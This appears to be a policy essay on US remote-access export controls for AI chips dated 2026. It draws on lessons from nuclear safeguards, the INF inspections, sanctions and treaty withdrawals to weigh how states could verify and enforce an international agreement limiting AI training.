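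Washington has found it harder to agree on rules for the rest of the world. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. The rule would have exempted close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and imposed a cap on many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

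### The rule of November 2026

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is meant to stop Chinese companies, which could not buy the best American chips, from renting time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and how data centres there sold computing power to China.

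The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The bureau will decide on applications case by case. If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received its chips, it needs a licence then. Data centres that already serve them must get one within 90 days.

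The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 chips, which is consistent with Nvidia's newer and faster models. Both numbers are small compared with the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train a leading model in 2024. The rule therefore covers much more than the largest training runs, though a higher limit would have made it easier to spread a large project over many unconnected sites.

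A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports naming the parties, products and quantities, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exemption does not apply to the main provision, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer.

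The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or videos. The definition, which WilmerHale quotes, excludes any system that generates new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent American chips in Johor to rank its products, but not to run a large chatbot for its customers.

Countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. The Battle Act of 1951 contained a similar threat, but against governments that were receiving American aid and protection. Malaysia and Brazil get less from Washington, and the rule burdens their companies but not their American competitors. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reported that analysts at CGS International expect American cloud companies to benefit.

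The legal basis is uncertain as well. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, but it has not become law. The bureau now claims that an existing rule already covered some rentals, including those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau wants companies that violated this reading to report themselves. Data centre operators that followed the earlier advice may see this, like the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, as a sign that American terms can change without warning.

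### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A range this wide is little help in judging whether enforcement is improving, and the figures are two years old.

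On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities over the alleged diversion of advanced chips. Malaysia responded by telling its data centres not to serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The government did so even though data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the country's approved investment in the first nine months of the year. But avoiding seven named customers is a small concession, and turning away Chinese demand altogether would cost Malaysia much more.

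Renting computing capacity abroad has probably become at least as important to China as smuggling chips. In October, the Institute for Progress estimated that overseas data centres would provide 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, with about three-quarters of that share coming from Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which cites Deutsche Welle. The institute supports tight controls and made its forecast before the new rule.

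Chinese companies also make their own chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose main processor was more advanced than many American officials had thought China could produce. SMIC made the processor with older Dutch lithography machines that Chinese companies could still buy. Chinese regulators have since discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, which gives domestic suppliers a more secure market. But Huawei's expected output for 2026, measured in computing power, is only a few percent of Nvidia's, so Chinese chips cannot yet replace the chips that the controls block.

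AI chips meet the condition of having few suppliers better than most goods on CoCom's list did, and for now they are hard to replace. The other two conditions seem less well met, because allies and partners bear much of the cost and the governments involved disagree on whether the purpose is to reduce a shared danger or to keep China behind.

### Leverage or containment

Supporters of the controls see them as a source of bargaining power, because China would give something to have them lifted. But tighter controls can weaken the United States' position if they make China doubt that supply would resume. Suppose unrestricted supply is worth *V* to China, it would lose *C* by accepting the limits in a proposed agreement, and it sees a probability *q* that the United States would keep its promise to supply. China gains from accepting only if *qV* > *C*. If *C* is 30, *V* is 100 and *q* is 40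 percent, the offer is worth 40 and China should accept. If tighter controls raise *V* to 120 but make China think they are probably permanent, so that *q* falls to 20 percent, the offer is worth only 24 and China should refuse.

American missile diplomacy with China shows that denying supply can lead to an agreement. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan and blocked exports of satellites and fast computers to China. China promised to follow the missile group's guidelines, and the sanctions ended in 1992. Washington imposed new sanctions in 1993 and lifted them the next year, after China agreed not to export missiles above the group's main threshold. China knew what it had to promise and saw supply resume once it made those promises. It complied poorly at first, and American officials kept reporting Chinese help for Pakistan's missiles,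 but in 2002 China issued an export control list much like the group's.

India's case supports the same conclusion, though the restrictions took much longer to have an effect. After three decades of them, India's reactors were short of uranium, and it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. In return, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it in 2008 from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and India kept its nuclear weapons. The shortage gave India a reason to bargain, but the United States also wanted India as a partner against China and lobbied hard for the exemption.

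The chip controls have not offered China a comparable way out. They depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on how safely it develops AI. Washington has relaxed them at times, but for reasons unrelated to safety. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare earth magnets. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. China could conclude from these episodes that it can get chips by threatening to withhold minerals or by letting Washington share in the profits, but it has no evidence from them that restraint in AI would be rewarded.

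China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction here means that the United States applies its law to dealings between China and other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University described the rule as technological containment driven by domestic pressure and rivalry between departments.

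Chinese state media have an obvious interest in this account, but some American evidence supports it. According to the bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Rush Doshi, a China official under Biden, attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned days earlier, in a post on X reported by VOA. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported that the bureau had also warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American law. A policy that discourages others from using Chinese chips, while denying China American ones, is easy to read as an attempt to hold back a competitor.

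The United States argues that computing power has military uses, whatever Beijing thinks of the motive. The official text mentions more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The exemption for recommender systems and the case-by-case review also count against the charge that the United States wants to cripple all Chinese technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called the rule a serious step towards closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to VOA. On this view, the controls are worth having even if they never lead to an agreement, because they slow a rival's military progress.

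China can also withhold supplies of its own. It suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Soviet Union never had comparable power over CoCom's members.

The United States can deny supply for its own sake or as a means of bargaining, but to bargain it must say what would end the controls. Rented computing power would be a good place to try this, since it is easier to take back than chips. The November rule restricts these rentals, which may push Chinese companies towards smuggled or domestic chips that nobody outside China can monitor. The bureau could instead license some rentals to companies that report large training runs and test their models for dangerous capabilities.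 China would still gain computing power, some of which its armed forces could use, so the first licences would have to be small. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, which gives Washington an early opportunity to publish such terms.

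## Checking and enforcing compliance

If Washington licensed Chinese companies to rent computing power on condition that they reported their large training runs, it would need a way to check the reports. A pause in training or a limit on capability would also require checks. Most of governments' experience with such checks comes from nuclear arms control. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that require it.

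### How nuclear safeguards work

A member of the NPT without nuclear weapons has to tell the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors check these declarations much as auditors check a bank. For each plant and period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The result would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything. A positive figure may mean someone has removed material, or only that some is stuck in the pipes. Inspectors therefore also take samples, compare the building with its declared design, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

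The IAEA plans this work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent of that isotope). Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not the minimum a bomb needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* mentions a proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

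Even the present figures are hard to meet at the largest plants. A commercial plant can extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel. If inspectors measure that flow to within 1 percent, their error can be as much as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors also have to find a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to make bomb components from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal. It would need one to three weeks starting from pure compounds of either metal, one to three months from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors have to visit. A state could also take small amounts over many months, which inspectors are more likely to notice in the material accounts than on any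 single visit.

Accounting of this kind does little to reveal a plant that a state has never declared. Iraq came close to making a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War while under IAEA inspection, and did some of the secret work on a site that inspectors regularly visited. In response, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it declare more of their activities and give inspectors access to more places. Baker found no known major failure of safeguards in states with the protocol, although an undiscovered programme would not appear in such a record.

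The inspectors' conclusions cover only what a state has placed under safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA found that safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three countries have nuclear weapons, which they made outside safeguards. The NPT's five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only to facilities they choose to offer. Under an AI agreement that copied this arrangement, inspectors would check the least in the countries with the most capable systems.

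### Inspections under the INF Treaty

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited the most sensitive American factories.

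The final treaty was narrower. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared bases and watched crews destroy them. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and up to 10 a year by the end. Inspectors named the site only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to take them there.

Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant in Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans installed an X-ray machine that could distinguish the two without revealing the SS-25's design.

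Soviet leaders accepted all this partly because they had reassessed the risk. They came to believe that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. A new leader can make such a reassessment easier. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic changes, such as new leadership, can make arms control possible.

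Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. Russia later allegedly violated the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, which American intelligence detected without inspectors. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, though it believed the test flights had begun years earlier.

### When inspections help the inspector attack

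Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that arms control agreements are uncommon because inspections must reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to defeat that state.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. With simpler letters than theirs, the first state will comply only if

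δ[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)]*R* ≥ δ*pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and *q* is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for compliance that a cheater would lose, which cannot exceed what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is the gain from becoming armed, compared with being punished. *k* is the cost of trying, and δ is again the weight a government gives to the next period.

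Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, *R* is 30, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least 54 percent of attempts if cheating has a 20 percent chance of success per period, and at least 95 percent if the chance is 30 percent. Monitoring must therefore be much better when a state can arm quickly.

In the model, monitoring must also leave the inspected state secure. More openness may help the monitoring state plan an attack, recruit spies or improve its own forces, and beyond some level of openness that state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating does not exceed the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting or rapid cheating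 was.

Their clearest case is Iraq after 1991. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that both concealed such work and protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed these inspections even after it had given up its weapons programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

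Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown France and others how few weapons it had in stock. The naval treaties avoided this problem because they needed no inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but concern over inspections may not have caused all of that spending. There is also less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American side.

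### Telling military and civilian uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this conflict worst. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also consider how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology may learn about many things the agreement does not cover. They assess 24 kinds of weapon technology on both counts, and the table gives examples of the four combinations.

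| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian forms easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few technical obstacles to an agreement | Warships: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military and civilian forms hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: close inspection needed, but tolerable | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: a "dead zone" for agreements |

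Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart by sight, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But states could accept close inspection because an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

In the 1970s, it became hard to verify limits on satellites without exposing military secrets. When the superpowers discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal sensitive information about other American space systems.

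Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and a government that let foreigners examine its algorithms would risk exposing much of its armed forces and industry. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, by watching the effects of each other's actions. They admit that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. This may be acceptable for a cyberattack on a hospital, but it is a poor safeguard against loss of control, because there might be no chance to respond after the first violation.

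Their verdict is convincing for a ban on military AI but less so for a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, because inspectors could enforce that limit without knowing the model's purpose. Their 24 technologies also leave out components such as microprocessors, so they include no direct precedent for an agreement on chips. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have banned all motor vehicles in the 1930s. Inspectors would not have had to tell army trucks from civilian ones, but countries would have lost trucks their economies needed. A limit on training would similarly deprive countries of economically useful AI models.

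It would not remove the danger of giving away secrets. A large data centre may contain a company's best model, its customers' data and military work. A list of all such centres would also be a list of targets, as Baruch's survey of uranium mines would have been.

Baker is more optimistic, provided that governments prepare. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. If engineers can build devices that confirm how a chip has been used without exposing the data, Baker thinks the remaining worries would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. He also recommends starting with a limited verification system, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. His case depends on devices that still needed substantial research when he wrote.

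### The proposed halt to superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for checking compliance with an AI agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until researchers know how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

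The proposed agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. Companies could continue to run existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would first find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would then track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of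 the visits.

The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable or undermines the checks. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher with an idea is much harder to find than a warehouse of chips. It would also require governments to watch people who had done nothing wrong.

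The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could also run its own checks. They would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions before considering harsher action. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would end the American lead, could leak sensitive information and had no political support when they wrote. They argue that the size of the risk justifies the plan's drawbacks, so a government that thinks extinction very unlikely has much less reason to accept it.

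### How many chips a violation needs

The checks depend on how much equipment a forbidden run requires. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer uses 40 percent of this capacity, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size the largest models had passed by 2025, would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁴ would take about 290 chips for the same time. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the larger run needs about 40 megawatts, which electricity companies and analysts of satellite images would probably notice. The smaller run needs about 0.4 megawatts and could be hidden in an ordinary commercial building.

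The agreement limits unmonitored chips to 16 because a group with that many would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But the group could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in 18 days, so the agreement could not reliably catch unapproved runs just above that threshold.

Better algorithms reduce all these numbers. If developers need *g* times fewer operations each year for the same result, a run that takes *N* chips today will take *N*/*g*ᵗ chips after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that *g* has been about 3. Fist and colleagues suggest it may be as high as 10. The table shows how many chips would match the result of today's run of 10²⁶ operations, again over 100 days.

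| Years from now | Chips if *g* is 3 | Chips if *g* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 290 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 29 |
| 4 | 360 | 3 |

Sixteen chips could match the result of today's 10²⁴ run about two years and eight months from now if *g* is 3, and 15 months from now if *g* is 10. Scher and colleagues therefore regard the research ban as necessary. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. An AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limits, whereas the IAEA can keep its significant quantities for decades because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year.

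A country with a million legal chips could also expel the inspectors and, in principle, complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three days. The run would take longer in practice because no company could coordinate so many chips perfectly, but even a month would give other governments little time to detect it and respond. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because destroying the chips would also end the safe uses of AI.

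### Which checks exist

By December 2026 governments had some parts of a verification system but had not combined them. The table separates checks already in use from those that are partial or only proposed.

| Check | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | In use | Show buildings and cooling, not what the chips compute |
| Export licences and reports on chip sales | In use | Miss smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
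| Mandatory notice of large models | In force in the EU above 10²⁵ operations | Depends on what the developer declares |
| Tests of models by governments or outside evaluators | In use, mostly voluntary | Cover only models that a company hands over |
| Software that estimates where a chip is | Early and optional | An owner can leave it off |
| Chips that reliably prove what they have computed | Research | Would have to withstand tampering by a state |
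| Treaty inspectors in data centres | Proposed | Could expose models, data and targets |
| Checks on forbidden research | Proposed | Ideas leave few physical traces |

The checks already in use could support an agreement to exchange information or test certain models, but none can show that a rival has stopped training. The most useful addition would be a device that can distinguish training a model from serving customers, since a government could then accept a pause in training without closing its data centres. China and the United States would both have to trust the device, so their engineers would need to test it together, ideally on chips that neither side considers secret.

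Coe and Vaynman suggest also reducing the conflict by letting a third party inspect and report only whether a state has complied. This could work for AI if both governments trusted the inspectors' home countries. But each would remember that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, and a leak of model weights could not be reversed.

### North Korea

Finding a violation does not stop it, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force if no permanent member uses its veto.

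North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that there had been several operations over three years, and therefore that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs showed what looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. When the agency demanded access in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

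The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor site but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Instead, it made a deal in October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions and later tightened them, but North Korea had carried out six tests by 2017.

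The inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Other governments responded weakly because North Korea could threaten a terrible war, depended little on American trade and had China's protection against the harshest measures. The 1994 deal was still better than no response, because its freeze delayed the programme.

### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council began imposing sanctions that December. In 2012 the United States and the European Union greatly reduced Iran's oil income.

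In 2015 Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and to let the IAEA closely monitor its nuclear plants. In return, the other parties lifted many sanctions. Under the limits, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from a few months. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors did not get such easy access to military bases, where visits might have helped the United States choose targets. They argue that Iran could safely accept only an imperfect deal.

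The agreement also had an unusual way to keep a Security Council veto from shielding a violator. If any of the major powers in the agreement complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that decision, which would let the sanctions return.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the United States withdrew in 2018, then began to exceed them. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran could have turned it into bomb components within weeks if everything else was ready. On 12 June the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran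 suspended cooperation with the agency, and for months inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was. Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

Sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal because Iran sold oil to many countries and the other powers offered to lift the sanctions in return for specific steps. The attacks on Iran destroyed equipment but left the world knowing less about Iran's nuclear material. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Whether or not the accusation is true, a government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors will remember it.

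### Whether sanctions and the treaty work

Sanctions may be more effective than the cases of North Korea and Iran suggest. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that they work mainly by deterring states, which then never face them. In 1976 and 1977 Congress made the American threat more credible by requiring the government to cut aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology. Miller found that states heavily dependent on the United States largely stopped starting weapons programmes afterwards. Most states that still started them had little to lose from American sanctions or had leaders who underestimated the threat, so the sanctions that Washington actually imposed usually failed.

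His explanation fits Taiwan and South Korea, which gave way under American pressure, better than Pakistan, which recovered its aid when Washington needed its help. Deterrence is hard to prove because the evidence is that something did not happen, and because countries that depended on the United States often had its protection too. The finding suggests that threatening to withhold AI chips or models could influence many smaller states but would be much less likely to force China to comply.

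The effect of the NPT itself is just as hard to measure. States that do not want the bomb are more willing to join, so the treaty could look very effective even if it had changed nothing. Suppose 100 states have no interest in a bomb and 20 others each have a 20 percent chance of starting a programme, whether or not they join. If 95 of the uninterested states and five of the interested ones join, about 1 percent of members will start a programme, compared with 15 percent of non-members.

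Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's willingness to make such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty itself had an effect.

This is the best statistical evidence that the NPT works, but the correction may be incomplete, because a government's attitude to treaties in general doesn't reliably show whether it wants a bomb. Membership also brought inspections and American attention, and the comparison cannot fully separate their effects from the effect of the promise itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well an AI agreement without inspections would work. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

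### What the leading state adds

The United States has given nuclear inspectors information they could not have gathered themselves, such as the photographs of North Korea's waste stores. Inspectors have no satellites or spies comparable to a great power's, and Baker notes that they rely on voluntary tips to find secret plants. For AI, American agencies could also share what chip designers and cloud companies know about their customers. But a tip is useful only if others believe it, and the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 are a reason to let an independent body check the evidence before anyone acts on it.

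The United States has also long paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. Funding could help sooner in AI than it did in the nuclear case, because so few people work on verification technology. The United States could pay for competing designs of monitoring devices and publish the results, so that other countries would not have to trust a device from an American company.

The leading state's most distinctive contribution is its power to punish violations, but this is also its least reliable one. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The slow response to the Russian missile partly supports this claim. The bombing of Iran shows that Washington will sometimes act, at least against a weaker state.

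A government usually enforces an agreement with an equally powerful country by ending its own restraint. The United States would mainly respond this way if China broke an agreement on AI training, but it would work only if the United States discovered a secret Chinese training run before losing most of its lead. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors under New START in 2022, and both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits. They could tolerate the uncertainty for a while because neither could quickly build enough extra missiles to change the balance. An AI agreement would need a shorter deadline, releasing each country from its promise if the other refused an inspection for even a few weeks.

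## Keeping the leader to its own agreement

An agreement protects a country against cheating if it releases that country from its promise when the other side refuses an inspection. But the United States has also left agreements that the other side was keeping. A government considering American terms on AI therefore has to estimate how long the United States would honour them.

The power that helps a leading state build an agreement also makes the agreement easy for it to leave, because other members can withhold little that it needs. A leading state can also write exemptions for itself, as the nuclear powers did with safeguards, and its next government may have campaigned against the agreement. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies still make unusually dependable promises, because they debate them in public and find them hard to reverse.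 The American record supports his argument for some agreements but not for others.

Doubts of this kind can decide whether a state joins. Suppose that joining costs it 50 at the start and brings a gain of 20 in each presidential term for as long as the United States stays in. If each new American government keeps the agreement with probability *s*, the expected gain over four terms is 20(1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³). That is about 55 if *s* is 75 percent, so the state should join. If *s* is 60 percent, the gain is only about 44 and it should refuse, although the American offer is the same. (The numbers are invented.)

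### The Senate and the test ban

In September 1996 President Clinton became the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone votes, and on 13 October 1999 only 48 senators voted for this one.

How the vote came about mattered as well as the arguments. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms, had put the treaty aside for two years because he wanted votes on other agreements first. When a Democratic senator threatened to hold up Senate business, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, called a quick vote that he was confident of winning. Senators had 18 hours of floor debate, whereas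 they had given the INF Treaty 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, said that without testing the United States would gradually lose confidence in its weapons, and he objected to a permanent ban. The administration answered that tests too small to detect had no military significance, and that the president could withdraw if officials could no longer certify an essential weapon. The directors of the three weapons laboratories supported the treaty, provided Congress fully funded other ways of checking the arsenal.

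By the end, 62 senators wanted to postpone the vote, but changing the schedule required all 100 to agree, and a few conservatives refused. Foreign governments could conclude that a president's signature is only a first step and that a small group of senators can decide what happens next.

The United States kept to the nuclear testing moratorium it had observed since 1992 for at least another 25 years. Many of the treaty's opponents supported the moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report*. Other countries thus got much of the restraint they wanted from the United States without a legal commitment.

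The vote still did harm. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* argued that it deprived the United States of the authority to ask others not to test, and of the treaty's on-site inspections. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secret nuclear tests, which China denied, according to WTOP News' *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks* (2026). The United States could not demand an inspection, because inspections begin only when the treaty enters into force. American ratification might not have brought it into force, since several other states that must ratify it have not done so either.

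### Three withdrawals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and then block the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty. He said it kept his government from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue states", and that Russia was no longer an enemy.

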